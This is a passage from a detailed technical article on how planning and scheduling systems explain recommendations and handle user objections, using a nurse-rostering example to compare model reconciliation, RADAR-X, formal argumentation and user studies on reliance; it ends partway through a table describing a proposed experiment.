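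A plan can also satisfy the constraint without giving the user what they wanted. When the question was why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, the new plan had him set it up, then continued as before without using it. On a larger ward, a solver told to put Ana on Friday night might add her as an extra nurse and keep Ben. The constraint should require both that Ana works and that Ben doesn't.

By definition, every plan for the restricted problem is also a plan for the original one, and the system checks this each time. This is useful because no question can produce a plan that the original rules forbid, but it also means the user can't lift a constraint or correct a fact. As long as Ana's leave is in the model, "Ana instead" will fail however the head nurse words it.

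### Telling the user only what they are missing

The system could also compare its own picture of the problem with the user's and explain only the difference. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) introduced this approach, called model reconciliation, in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. Let M be the user's model and π\* the recommended plan, which is the best plan in the system's model. An explanation is a set of changes E to the user's model such that

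C(π\*, M + E) = C\*(M + E)

where C(π\*, M + E) is the cost of the recommended plan in the changed model and C\*(M + E) is the cost of the best plan in that model. In other words, once the user knows E, the recommendation is the best plan by their own reckoning too. The system looks for the smallest such set.

In the paper's example, a robot must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. It plans to pick up a block, tuck in its arm, move, and put the block down. A user who doesn't know about these requirements would see no reason for the tucking. The user's model lacks three things that the robot's has: the rule that moving requires a tucked arm, the rule that moving requires crouching, and the fact that tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch. Adding the first rule is enough to make the plan the best one in the user's model, so the system tells the user only that rule.

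Such a short explanation can fail if the user learns more. If the user later hears that moving requires crouching, but not that tucking the arm meets this requirement, the plan will seem to lack a step. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if learning about the remaining differences can't undo it in this way. Monotonic explanations can be longer because they have to cover every difference that matters to the plan.

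The head nurse's model contains k2 and k4. Adding either k1 or k3 would rule out Cem and leave only Ben, so there are two smallest explanations, but neither would give her the full repair for Cem. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, notes that the smallest explanation is often not unique and that users value equivalent explanations differently.

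To use this method, the system needs to know what the user believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume the system has the user's model in the same form as its own, though they acknowledge that in practice it would have to learn that model. Krarup and colleagues avoid this assumption because they don't think a system can know why a user is asking. On a ward, the system would have to know that the head nurse had overlooked the certificate and the day shift.

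A bigger limitation is that every change brings the user's model closer to the system's. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that a user could instead negotiate, for example to have the robot's model updated, but their method doesn't compute such changes. The later book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) also defines an explanation as an update to the user's model. If Cem has passed his certificate and the records are out of date, a system using model reconciliation would wrongly tell the head nurse that he hasn't.

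### RADAR-X: from an alternative to a revised plan

Valmeekam and colleagues built RADAR-X on model reconciliation, but it starts from an alternative the user names. In their example, a fire chief in Tempe, Arizona, wants to respond to a small fire by sending both small and big engines, posting on social media and addressing the media himself. The system's model rules out sending both kinds of engine. It also rules out addressing the media after the post, because reporters will already have picked up the news.

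The system looks for the smallest correction to the chief's understanding of the situation that would rule out his alternative. The fact about the post is enough, so the system tells him only that. He still doesn't know about the engines, so he could object again with a plan that includes both.

RADAR-X also treats the alternative as evidence of what the user wants, and can use it to suggest a revised plan in three ways:

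- It can find the plan that keeps as many of the chief's four actions as possible. In the example, this plan sends the small engines and has him address the media. But he may care more about the two actions it drops.
- It can show him each set of conflicting actions and ask which action to give up.
- It can list the largest combinations of his actions that could work together. There are four here, each with one kind of engine and one way of informing the public.

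Asking the user to choose is more likely to produce a plan he wants, but it takes more computation because the system has to search through subsets of his actions.

If the user's alternative is feasible but costs more, RADAR-X reports the difference in cost and lets the user either insist on the alternative or ask for an explanation. Valmeekam and colleagues chose not to forbid costlier plans because the user is in charge and may have preferences the model lacks. The rule is also sensible for the head nurse, who shouldn't have to prove the ward's weights are wrong before she can choose Ana.

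All three kinds of revised plan still assume that the system's rules are correct. The chief can choose between the post and the media appearance, but he can't object that he could do both. In the model, doing both is impossible, though its designers probably just considered it unnecessary.

### What can "non-relaxable" hide?

The statement "Cem breaks k1" combines a rule, that the nurse must hold a certificate, with a fact, that Cem has none. The label "non-relaxable" applies only to the rule. If Cem earned his certificate last week, the head nurse can have the record corrected, and k1 no longer excludes him. If a colleague then takes his day shift, k3 doesn't exclude Cem either, and he can work on Friday night without anyone lifting a non-relaxable constraint.

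The naval paper has the same problem. It lists the ammunition supply as non-relaxable, and a crew can't produce more during an attack, but the recorded supply could be wrong. An operator might also accept the rules on the use of force but reply that the system has misidentified the object it is applying them to.

The rule itself may be someone's choice, like the decision to forbid understaffing instead of penalising it. The head nurse can't tell from the words "nobody works a day shift and the night that follows" whether k3 comes from the law, a union agreement or a former manager's habit. If the system presents its designer's choice as a fixed limit, users may never ask the person who could change it.

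A system can reduce this risk by storing the origin of each constraint and the source and date of each fact. "According to staff records last updated on 1 March, Cem has no intensive-care certificate" gives the head nurse something she can check. For k3, the system could name the regulation or the person responsible for the policy. This takes little computation, but someone has to keep the information up to date.

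### Who can change the decision?

Anyone who can see the roster could safely ask the system what would happen if a constraint were lifted or changed, as long as the answer doesn't reveal private information. Making the change should require authority, and who has it depends on the objection. Ana has to confirm that she will move her leave. The staff office can correct Cem's record once it has seen the certificate. The ward's management sets the penalty for turning down a request, and k3 may be outside the hospital's control.

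Without such checks, a user could get any plan by asserting convenient facts. But if the checks are too slow, the objection may not be accepted until after Friday. One compromise is to show the roster that would follow if the claim were true, and mark it as provisional until the right person confirms the claim. A waiver should also have an end date, or the system might apply a one-time exception to every later roster.

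People affected by a decision may have grounds to object even if they don't use the system. In the position paper *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) argue that explanations alone don't make a decision contestable. The person objecting also needs grounds for the objection and a way to exchange information with the system, and the system must be able to correct itself when the objection succeeds. They cite the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which includes a right to contest certain automated decisions. That right covers decisions made without human involvement, so it may not apply to a roster that a head nurse approves.

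An objection can target an output, the way a model reached it, or the model as a whole. Suppose, for example, that a bank's rule awards loans only to people in continuous employment, defined as having a job and no career breaks. An applicant whose employer encouraged her to take time off for training could contest the bank's refusal on those grounds. A regulator could contest the definition itself without referring to any applicant. In both cases, the bank could respond by adding an exception for breaks taken for training or parental leave.

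On the ward, Ben could contest his Friday shift, Cem could contest the claim that he has no certificate, and a union could contest the rule k1. Cem needs to see the fact about him that the system used, while the union needs to see the rule and how it affects all the nurses.

Leofante and colleagues also criticise explanations that only tell people what they could change to get a different result, because such explanations ignore the possibility that the decision was wrong. Minimal repairs have this weakness too. "Ana could move her leave" assumes that she still has leave on Friday. If she cancelled it last month, she has no leave to move, and the hospital should correct its record. A system that offers a repair should therefore also ask whether the facts behind it are correct.

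The paper doesn't test a contestable system of its own, and it reports that computational methods for contesting decisions are mostly lacking. A solver can already rerun a problem with corrected data or different weights, but someone still has to connect those steps to a procedure for deciding whose objection counts.

### How long can the exchange go on?

In an office, there is usually time for several rounds. In Krarup and colleagues' tests, adding one restriction typically changed the time to find a first plan by less than four seconds. They also added up to twelve restrictions, one at a time, to each of 30 problems. For 20 of those problems, the planner still found a plan within five minutes after the twelfth restriction. The failures mostly came from a single awkward restriction, so a long conversation isn't necessarily slow, but any one question could leave the planner without a plan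 in time.

RADAR-X took about 51 seconds to explain why the fire chief's alternative was impossible and about 30 seconds to find either the conflicts or the workable combinations. Valmeekam and colleagues consider this acceptable because people in such situations usually deliberate before making a final decision, but an operator facing an incoming threat couldn't wait that long.

When time is short, the system can't ask the user questions, search repeatedly or make any change that needs permission from someone who isn't present. A naval system could still test a complete alternative or give a prepared reply. It should also accept factual corrections, because otherwise it might keep defending a recommendation that the operator knows is wrong. It should record disputes about priorities or the rules themselves for later review and let the operator decide in the meantime.

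With more time, the exchange can end in several ways. Krarup and colleagues describe users who accept the original plan after exploring others, adopt one of the new plans, or reject everything the planner offers. They point out that the system can't tell which has happened from the questions alone. A user who stops asking may be convinced or may have given up, so the system needs an explicit choice from the head nurse before it publishes the roster.

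The system also needs a way to stop when the user keeps objecting but adds nothing new. If she hasn't named an untested alternative or disputed another fact, constraint or weight, another search would return the same result. The system can then show her the best feasible roster that meets her wish, if there is one, and name the person who could change whatever still prevents her from getting it.

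## What does formal argumentation add to a list of broken constraints?

Suppose the head nurse objects that Ana will move her leave, and the system replies that the staff office hasn't confirmed it. The list of broken constraints includes k2 but not her objection or the reply. Formal argumentation, a branch of AI research, represents claims and objections as a graph, so a program can work out which claims to accept. Some researchers use the graph to look for faults in a complete schedule, while others use it to run a dialogue with the user.

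### Arguments, attacks and stable sets

Most of this work starts from a definition that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. An argumentation framework is a pair (Args, ⇝), where Args is a set of arguments and a ⇝ b means that argument a attacks argument b. The definition doesn't specify what an argument contains or why it attacks another, so researchers call this *abstract* argumentation.

Suppose we accept some of the arguments and call them E:

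- E is *conflict-free* if no argument in E attacks an argument in E.
- E is *stable* if it is conflict-free and also attacks every argument outside E.

For Friday night, the arguments could be "Ana covers the shift", "Ben covers it" and "Cem covers it". Only one nurse is needed, so each argument attacks the other two. The stable sets are {Ana}, {Ben} and {Cem}. A set containing both Ana and Ben is not conflict-free, and the empty set is conflict-free but not stable, because it attacks nothing. So far, the graph encodes only the requirement that exactly one nurse work the shift, and none of the constraints k1 to k4.

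### A schedule as a set of arguments

*Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling* (Čyras, Letsios and colleagues, 2018) applies these definitions to a standard problem in which m identical machines share n jobs. Each machine does one job at a time, and the aim is for the last machine to finish as early as possible. In the paper's running example, the machines are nurses and the jobs are their tasks.

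The graph has one argument, a(i, j), for each possible assignment of job j to machine i. Two arguments attack each other if they give the same job to different machines. A schedule corresponds to the set of arguments for the assignments it makes, and it is feasible exactly when that set is stable. If the schedule gives one job to two machines, the set contains an attack. If it leaves a job out, no argument in the set attacks the arguments that would assign that job. With two nurses and two tasks, there are four arguments and four stable sets, one for each feasible schedule.

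An infeasible schedule always has one of two visible faults: an attack within its set of arguments, or an argument outside the set that nothing in the set attacks. The system uses a template to turn the fault into a sentence, such as "job 2 is not scheduled".

### How changed attacks show that a schedule could be better

To test whether a feasible schedule is any good, the program changes some of the attacks. Let T(i) be the time at which machine i finishes and p(j) the length of job j. For each job j on a machine i that finishes last, and each other machine i′, the program makes two tests:

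- Moving j to i′ helps if T(i) > T(i′) + p(j). The program then removes the attack by a(i, j) on a(i′, j).
- Swapping j for a shorter job j′ on i′ helps if T(i) + p(j′) > T(i′) + p(j). The program then adds an attack by a(i′, j′) on a(i, j).

Suppose job X takes 5 hours, and jobs Y and Z take 3 hours each. The user puts X and Y on machine 1 and Z on machine 2, so machine 1 finishes after 8 hours and machine 2 after 3.

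| Change | Test | Last finish after the change | Effect on the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move X to machine 2 | 8 > 3 + 5? No | 8 | None |
| Move Y to machine 2 | 8 > 3 + 3? Yes | 6 | "Y on 1" no longer attacks "Y on 2" |
| Swap X and Z | 8 + 3 > 3 + 5? Yes | 6 | "Z on 2" now attacks "X on 1" |

The user's set is {X on 1, Y on 1, Z on 2}. Only "Y on 1" attacked "Y on 2", so once that attack disappears, nothing in the set attacks "Y on 2" and the set is no longer stable. The system can then explain that moving Y to machine 2 would make the whole schedule finish earlier. The swap also produces a second fault, because two arguments in the set now conflict.

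A user can also forbid an assignment or insist on one. If the user forbids it, the program makes its argument attack itself, so no conflict-free set can contain it. If the user insists on it, the program removes every attack on its argument, so every stable set has to contain it. When a nurse is ill, the program makes every argument that assigns her a job attack itself. When a job is cancelled, the program should delete it. The paper suggests forbidding the job on every machine instead, but each job still has to be assigned to a machine, so no schedule would be stable.

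On the ward, self-attacks would exclude Ana and Cem and leave {Ben} as the only stable set. That is the right result, but the graph contains less information than the list of broken constraints. Ana's and Cem's arguments each attack themselves once, so the graph doesn't show that Cem breaks both k1 and k3 or that Ana could move her leave. To tell the head nurse either fact, the system has to store the constraints alongside the graph.

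Some constraints are also hard to express as attacks. An attack links only two arguments, but four shifts could together take a nurse over her weekly cap on hours even though no two of them conflict. Čyras and colleagues leave limits on shifts per week to future work. The rest rule, k3, does link two assignments, but once it is added, stable sets and feasible schedules may no longer match. If all three nurses worked Friday's day shift, those assignments would attack every assignment to the night shift. The set could then be stable even though nobody worked that night.

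### Efficient does not mean optimal

Building the graph takes on the order of nm² steps. Checking whether a schedule's set is stable takes on the order of n²m², because the program may have to compare every pair of arguments. With 10 nurses and 100 tasks, there are 1,000 arguments and about a million pairs, which is easy for a computer. This speed depends on the user proposing a complete schedule. If the head nurse says only "not Ben", the program still has to search, and finding a stable set in an arbitrary graph is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

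Finding the best schedule is also NP-hard, so Čyras and colleagues use a stable set to certify only that a schedule is *efficient*, meaning that it is feasible and passes both tests. An efficient schedule may not be optimal. Suppose one machine has two 5-hour jobs and the other has four 2-hour jobs. The first finishes at 10 and the second at 8. Moving a 5-hour job would make the second machine finish at 13, and swapping it for a 2-hour job would make it finish at 11. The schedule passes both tests, so its set is stable, but exchanging one 5-hour job for two 2-hour jobs would let both machines finish at 9.

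An efficient schedule takes at most twice as long as the best one, though. If no move helps, the last machine finishes at most one job's length after the least busy machine. The least busy machine finishes no later than the best possible schedule would, and no single job takes longer than that schedule.

The tests can also reject an optimal schedule. The paper claims that every optimal schedule passes both tests, but its proof doesn't cover ties. Suppose one nurse has a 4-hour task, another has two 2-hour tasks and a third has a 1-hour task. The last finish is at 4 hours, which is optimal because one task takes 4 hours. Yet 4 > 1 + 2, so the program would report that moving a 2-hour task to the third nurse makes the last finish earlier. It doesn't, because the first nurse still finishes at 4 hours. The program could avoid such false explanations by calculating the new last finish before suggesting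 a move.

Treating the cost as a constraint, as with k5, avoids both errors if the solver finishes its search, because the answer then covers every possible schedule. This search may take much longer than the two tests.

### From the graph to working tools

*AI-assisted Schedule Explainer for Nurse Rostering* (Čyras, Karamlou and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for a nurse in charge of a shift who has to reassign patient procedures when something unexpected happens. The tool first shows assignments that are infeasible or go against the nurse's fixed decisions. It then lists moves and swaps in order of the time they would save. The nurse sees one explanation at a time and can apply the suggested change, and the tool then rechecks the schedule. With up to 1,000 possible assignments, it generates the explanations in well under a second on a modest computer.

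Irandoust and Benaskeur proposed predicting which objections the user will raise. Ranking reasons by time saved is simpler, but a nurse who follows the suggestions one by one may reach a schedule for which the tool has no more suggestions even though a better schedule exists, as in the example with two 5-hour jobs on one machine. The designers describe the nurse-rostering interface as an illustration of the idea and don't intend it for real rosters.

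Leigh, Letsios and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation*, extended the method to workers who travel between jobs. They developed it with Terranova, an Italian company that makes software for utilities. Each worker's cost is a weighted sum of working time and distance travelled, and the aim is to keep the highest cost as low as possible. Moving a job to another worker now also changes both routes. If the new worker visits job j between stops u and v, the extra distance is

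d(u, j) + d(j, v) − d(u, v)

where d is the distance between two places.

A separate graph tests the order of each worker's visits. In one example from the paper, a worker starts and ends at (0, 0), with one job at (3, 4) and two at (5, 12). Visiting the nearer job between the other two makes the route about 42.5 units long. Visiting it first shortens the route to about 26.2. The graph marks the badly placed visit with a self-attack. The method doesn't use argumentation to check that each job has exactly one place in the sequence.

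Skills work like forbidden assignments. If a job requires a skill that a worker lacks, the argument for that assignment attacks itself. Instruments, such as a van or a set of tools, have a separate graph. Its arguments pair jobs with instruments, and a pair attacks itself if one worker has the job and another has the instrument. A self-attack can mean that a visit should come earlier, that a worker is unqualified, or that another worker has the van. To explain a self-attack, the system must identify which graph it came from.

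The tool also worked poorly when a schedule needed a different kind of change from the one it suggested. In the company's user study, one job required two instruments that different workers had. Moving the job to either worker still left it without one of the instruments, and the tool's suggestions repeated in a loop. The solution was to move an instrument. A search for minimal repairs could have found this if the model had allowed changes to who had each instrument.

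### Explaining a plan through dialogue

Systems from the Scrutable Autonomous Systems project (SAsSy) at the University of Aberdeen build arguments from rules, so a user can question the contents of each argument. A strict rule has no exceptions, while a defeasible rule is usually true but can have some. For example, "a flooded road is closed" is strict, whereas "a snow-covered road is closed" is defeasible, because someone may have ploughed the road.

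In *Demo* (Tintarev and Kutlak, 2014), a delivery driver travelling from Edinburgh to Inverness asks why the plan doesn't go straight to Perth. The system answers that going through Stirling is faster because traffic is very slow. When the driver asks why traffic is slow, the system cites an accident on the bridge. If the driver knows the accident is no longer causing problems, they can delete it from the system's facts. The argument against the direct route then fails, and the system again recommends going straight to Perth.

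The system leaves exceptions out of the text to make it easier to read, but this omission may hide the detail that matters most to the driver. A driver who has just seen a snowplough won't know to mention it if the explanation says only that snow has closed the road.

Another SAsSy demonstration involves an expectation failure like the ones in the naval paper. In *Scrutable Plan Enactment via Argumentation and Natural Language Generation* (Caminada, Kutlak and colleagues), an operator expects a drone to return to base after taking photographs, but it announces that it will fly to airfield B. The operator asks why it rejected the base and learns that a malfunction requires an immediate landing. Asked about airfield A, the system replies that visibility there is too low for a visual landing. If the operator then suggests an automated landing, the system can answer that it has detected no instrument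 landing system at the airfield.

To decide which arguments survive, the project mostly used Dung's *grounded* set, which a program can build step by step. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects the arguments that these attack, then accepts any argument whose attackers it has all rejected, and continues until nothing changes. Suppose the discussion of Ana has produced four arguments:

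| Argument | What it attacks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ana can cover Friday night | Nothing | Rejected |
| Ana is on leave | "Ana can cover Friday night" | Accepted |
| Ana has moved her leave | "Ana is on leave" | Rejected |
| The staff office hasn't confirmed the move | "Ana has moved her leave" | Accepted |

If the head nurse adds that the confirmation arrived this morning, her new argument defeats the last one in the table. The claim that Ana has moved her leave then stands, and she becomes available. A stable set gives the same result here but, unlike the grounded set, it does not exist for every graph.

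*Argument based plan explanation*, a later chapter on the project, describes a dialogue that shows whether an argument belongs to the grounded set. The system claims that an argument has to hold, and the user replies with something that could be true instead. The system must then find an argument against that reply. The user can keep raising possibilities, but has to concede once every attack on the system's argument has failed. The user doesn't have to go through arguments about points they already accept. With the right strategy, the system can win exactly when its argument is in the grounded set. The project's prototype used an earlier version of this dialogue that lacked that guarantee.

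*Explanation–Question–Response dialogue* (Castagna, McBurney and Parsons, 2024) proposes a simpler set of rules for such exchanges, intended for both people and software. It too requires the information the user receives to be justified within an argumentation framework.

### What if the user wins the argument?

Model reconciliation explains a plan by correcting the user's beliefs about the problem, so the system must know what those beliefs are. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) replaces that requirement with a dialogue. The user can ask for a reason, the system can support its claim, and either side can refute a statement or reply that they understand. The aim is for the user to understand the decision, even if they still disagree with it.

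In their definition, an argument is a pair ⟨Γ, φ⟩, where Γ is a consistent set of premises that proves the claim φ, and no smaller part of Γ proves it. Such arguments are closely related to minimal conflicts. The conflict for "not Ben" was {f, k2, k3}, where f is the head nurse's wish. Without f, the remaining constraints k2 and k3 prove that Ben has to work. This set of premises is minimal because if either were removed, someone else could cover the shift. A program that finds minimal conflicts can therefore supply arguments for the dialogue without further search.

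The dialogue always ends, because each side has a limited number of statements and can't repeat its moves. Vasileiou and colleagues also prove that it always succeeds. Success here means that, at the end, the user adopts as many of the system's premises as are needed to derive its decision, and drops any earlier beliefs that contradict them. In the paper's worked example, the user refutes one of the system's premises, and the system has no answer. Both sides then reply that they understand, and the dialogue still counts as a success.

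The proof is more reasonable than this may sound, since it concerns beliefs about the *system's* knowledge. A head nurse can understand that the system treats Cem as uncertified without believing that he is. But if she points out that he passed his exam last week and the system has no counterargument, these rules don't require it to correct the record. The SAsSy systems are better suited to this case because users can change the facts.

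Vasileiou and colleagues estimate understanding by how closely the user's statements and their consequences match the system's. In the worked example, the match reaches 0.90 after the dialogue and 0.50 after a single explanation. The higher score mostly shows that the dialogue passed on more statements. In computer simulations, the largest problems, with about 80,000 statements, led to dialogues of roughly 100 moves or more, which is too many for a head nurse to read.

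### Do attacks only restate the constraints?

In the scheduling graphs, formal argumentation adds little to a list of broken constraints. By the time the program removes the attack on "Y on 2", it has already found that moving Y would help, and it could tell the user then. Čyras and colleagues prove that their graphs reveal every fault of the kinds they test for, and that each explanation involves at most two assignments. A plain list of the failed tests would have the same advantages. The graphs also contain only possible assignments, so they cannot represent an objection to the facts or a reply to that objection.

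The SAsSy rules can do more, particularly with exceptions. A programmer could instead write an exception into a constraint, so that a road is closed if it is snow-covered and nobody has ploughed it. A solver would then reach the same conclusion as the argumentation system. However, once Ana's leave has moved, k2 no longer excludes her and disappears from the list of broken constraints. An argument graph can keep both the original objection and the reason it failed, which would help a colleague who later wonders why Ana worked that Friday.

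*ArgRE* (2026), a system in which software agents negotiate technical requirements, keeps this kind of record. If someone asks why the agents relaxed a limit of 500 milliseconds, the graph links the original proposal to the final design through a criticism of the proposal's cost and several revisions. A version without argumentation, which combined the proposals according to their priorities, gave no structured answer. But that version didn't expose its intermediate reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show that a graph is better than an ordinary log of changes and reasons.

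Argumentation's handling of priorities is a weaker point in its favour. In the SAsSy systems, when two arguments attack each other, only the attack from the argument with the preferred rule counts. This prevents a deadlock, but the preference is outside the graph. *Argument based plan explanation* acknowledges that the dialogue therefore can't explain the preference directly, and suggests representing preferences as arguments in future. A head nurse who asks why overtime matters more than Ben's request would learn only that it ranks higher. This ranking, like the one in EXPRES, also can't represent penalties that add up.

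Counter-objections are the best reason to use a graph. Each reply in the graph attacks the objection it answers, which shows which response defeats which objection. The 2006 naval paper doesn't specify how to record this. If the operator who wants to wait for the radar shows that the threat will stay in range, the system's reply fails and the proposal to wait stands again, unless the system has another argument against it. The graph can't establish whether the threat will stay in range or whether waiting would break some other constraint, so the system must still run the feasibility check on the new plan.

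## Do these explanations help users decide better?

Two studies have measured whether people make better plans with these tools, and both found that they do. Most other tests recorded which explanations people liked or whether they accepted the advice. None of this work measured what happens when a user objects to a recommendation that is wrong.

### Repairing schedules at Terranova

Leigh and colleagues asked 28 Terranova employees to revise schedules that were infeasible or inefficient. Each person answered half the questions by hand and half with the argumentation tool. The researchers varied which half came with the tool so that easier questions wouldn't favour either method. With the tool, 74% of answers were correct, compared with 54% by hand. The median time per question fell from 368 seconds to 71.

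These differences are large, but the explanations may account for little of them. The tool also calculates costs, draws charts of travel and working time, and lists changes to try. People working by hand had to calculate the distances between map coordinates. A tool that did the arithmetic but gave no explanations might have saved just as much time, but the study didn't include one.

The marking also favoured people using the tool. A revised schedule counted as correct if it passed the tool's own checks, so they could keep changing it until it passed, while people working by hand had no such guide. On one question about working time, the tool recommended a schedule that could have been better, and every respondent gave an answer that was optimal by the tool's standards. Tool users may have stopped looking once the tool suggested no more changes.

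People did better by hand on a question that asked for the best of three finished schedules, perhaps because the answer was fairly easy to see from the routes. Only 29% of respondents gave a correct schedule on the question where the tool's suggestions looped.

Sessions lasted almost two and a half hours on average, and in one group only half the respondents reached the end. The researchers marked only the questions that people answered, so the scores could be biased if those who skipped questions were weaker than the rest. The researchers report a "significant positive correlation" between answering more questions and accuracy, but print it as r = −.37, which would be a negative one. The test comparing 54% with 74% also makes the result look more certain than it is, because it treats 608 answers from only 28 people as independent.

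### Planning with and without the conflicts

Eifler and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the explanations in *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*. Everyone in their study used the same planning tool, but only half could ask why a plan left out a goal and learn which other goals they would have to give up to include it. The researchers compared 20 people who had the explanations with 20 who didn't on each of three tasks: delivering packages by truck, driving a family to its afternoon activities, and collecting data with a Mars rover.

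Every goal had a fixed value. Participants received £5, plus £1.50 for a plan that reached 60% of the highest possible total value, £2 for 80% and £2.50 for 100%.

In the family task, people with explanations found clearly better plans. In the truck task, their lead was smaller and appeared after about 12 minutes. In the rover task, they were ahead for the first 21 minutes, but both groups had reached only about 80% after half an hour. Eifler and colleagues think task difficulty explains much of this pattern. Explanations add little when people can easily find a good plan without them, or when the task is too hard to finish in the time available. In the rover task, the advantage was larger among people who had used the tool before.

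How the researchers selected participants may have exaggerated the benefit. Of the 50 people who had access to explanations, they removed 11 who never asked a question. They couldn't apply the same test to the group without explanations, and removed two people from it who hadn't completed the study properly. Someone who ignores the explanations may also put less effort into the plan, so removing such people from only one group could raise that group's average. Nine of the 11 were in the truck task. The researchers removed nobody from the family task, but 14 of its 20 participants with explanations had returned from the truck task, so they had presumably already passed this filter.

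People who asked more questions tended to find better plans, with a correlation of about 0.3 in each task. In groups of 20, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

Seven participants who weren't given explanations said they would have liked to know which goals conflicted. Thirteen wanted the rules of the task clarified, for example whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect. Knowing which goals conflict doesn't clarify such rules, but a system that stored the constraints behind each conflict sometimes could.

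This is good evidence that accurate information about conflicts can help people plan. However, the planner had no information about how much each goal was worth and only tried to meet the goals the participant had selected. Participants therefore never had to decide whether to trust it on which plan was best.

### Which explanations do people like?

In a second study by Krarup and colleagues, 20 volunteers questioned the plan for the warehouse robots Tom and Jerry. All of them could ask for a change and see the new plan beside the original, but the interface highlighted the differences and costs for only ten. Those ten gave the explanations a median rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 in the other group, and asked more questions on average (5.1 compared with 3.7). Overall, participants mostly asked about adding or removing an action.

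The paper reports a p-value of about 0.0000001 for the difference in ratings (t = 5.57). With 20 people, that t value would give a larger p-value, so the test seems to treat each person's several ratings as independent. Even with the highlighting, some participants wanted more. One expected a good explanation to cover "the rules for the plan", and another wanted the logic behind each choice of action.

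Pozanco et al. asked J.P. Morgan employees to choose the most satisfying explanations. EXPRES's explanations received 55 of the 84 choices in one scenario and 51 in the other, and explanations written by colleagues received the rest. The researchers picked the colleagues' explanations to show a range of approaches, not because they were the best, and some contain typing errors as printed. In both scenarios, the vaguest of the colleagues' explanations was more popular than the least popular one from EXPRES.

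In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), 130 people read explanations of why a meeting schedule was chosen over an alternative, and they clearly preferred the shorter ones. This is a reason to keep explanations brief, but it doesn't show that brief explanations lead to better decisions.

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) gave 20 practising auditors the output of a simulated expert system with three kinds of explanation: a trace of its steps, a justification for its conclusions, and an account of its strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors. Justifications changed their attitudes the most, which fits Swartout's complaint about traces.

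Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply in other fields where decisions rest on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. But people in those fields are also the least likely to notice when a convincing explanation has led them to accept bad advice.

### Why acceptance is the wrong measure

If Cem's record were out of date, "Cem has no intensive-care certificate" would probably persuade the head nurse just as well as if it were true. She would drop a good alternative because of the explanation, and this would count as a success in a study that measured acceptance.

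*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance is a better standard than how often people agree with a system, because agreement rises whether they accept more correct advice or more incorrect advice.

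The 2006 naval module was meant to reduce under-reliance. If operators also accepted more unsound recommendations, it could leave the ship worse off.

### What happens when the advice is wrong?

A recent experiment shows how explanations can increase acceptance without helping people spot errors. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person judged 16 cars with advice from a language model that was right 75% of the time, according to a standard set by three car experts. Half the participants also read the model's reasons. The results, averaged over the other conditions, were:

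| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was correct | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected the advice when it was incorrect | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The reasons raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points, which was barely significant in a one-sided test. The gain came from people following correct advice more often. They were no better at rejecting incorrect advice, and the small drop in how often they did so, shown in the table, could be chance.

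The researchers also varied whether participants saw the model's separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the car's specifications alone. Seeing these verdicts made people more likely to follow the advice whether it was right or wrong, and rejections of incorrect advice fell from 41.9% to 35.8%. The effect appeared when the two verdicts agreed, although the advice was no more accurate in those cases. A head nurse who sees two reasons against Cem might similarly take the second as confirmation of the first, even if both come from the same outdated record.

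People made 66.9% of their decisions correctly when given both the reasons and the separate verdicts, compared with 61.8% when given neither. They would have reached 75% by always following the advice. When advice is usually right, almost anything that makes people follow it more often will improve their results.

The same change in behaviour can do harm when the advice is less accurate. Compared with people who saw only the overall verdict, those who saw everything were 9.6 percentage points more likely to follow correct advice and 8.4 points less likely to reject incorrect advice. If the advice had been right only 40% of the time and people had behaved in the same way, the fuller display would have lowered their accuracy by about one point:

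0.4 × 9.6 − 0.6 × 8.4 = −1.2

A system that answers a head nurse's objections is probably wrong more often about the recommendations she disputes than about the others, because she is more likely to object when she has information the system lacks. It could be right 95% of the time overall and much less often when she objects.

Earlier studies also suggest caution. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI predictions improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. They also cite experiments in which explanations made people accept advice whether or not it was correct. Making people do more work before they accept advice has reduced over-reliance in some studies.

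### Are broken constraints easier to check?

Constraint-based reasons might help users more because users can often check them. Mishra and colleagues cite research that found that whether people can verify a claim predicts their reliance better than whether they receive an explanation. The head nurse can make one phone call to find out whether Cem has a certificate, but someone who reads that a used car looks well kept still has to judge whether its price is reasonable.

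A true reason can still support a bad recommendation. Suppose the system recommends Ben without knowing that he is ill. It tells the head nurse that Cem, her alternative, has no certificate. She checks, and this is correct, so she may accept Ben although he can't work. The explanation covers only the constraints her alternative would break, so checking it won't reveal a problem with the recommendation. A minimal conflict may also seem final because it is a proof, even though the proof depends on the system's data and rules.

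Experiments don't yet show which effect is stronger. The people judging car prices read reasons that a language model wrote to support its verdict. The earlier experiments on over-reliance that Mishra and colleagues describe tested, for example, second opinions from another AI and feature-importance explanations, which show how much each input contributed to a prediction. Eifler and colleagues did test reasons based on conflicts, but their system made no wrong recommendations for participants to catch.

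### A study of users who object

To test the method from 2006, researchers would need to separate the effect of the broken constraints from the effect of receiving any reply at all. Participants who know how to draw up rosters could first write down whom they would choose, then see the system's recommendation without reasons. Anyone who disagreed would enter an alternative, and the program would then pick one of four replies at random. For "Cem instead", these could be:

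| Type of reply | What the participant reads |
|---|---|
| No reason | "The recommendation is still Ben." |
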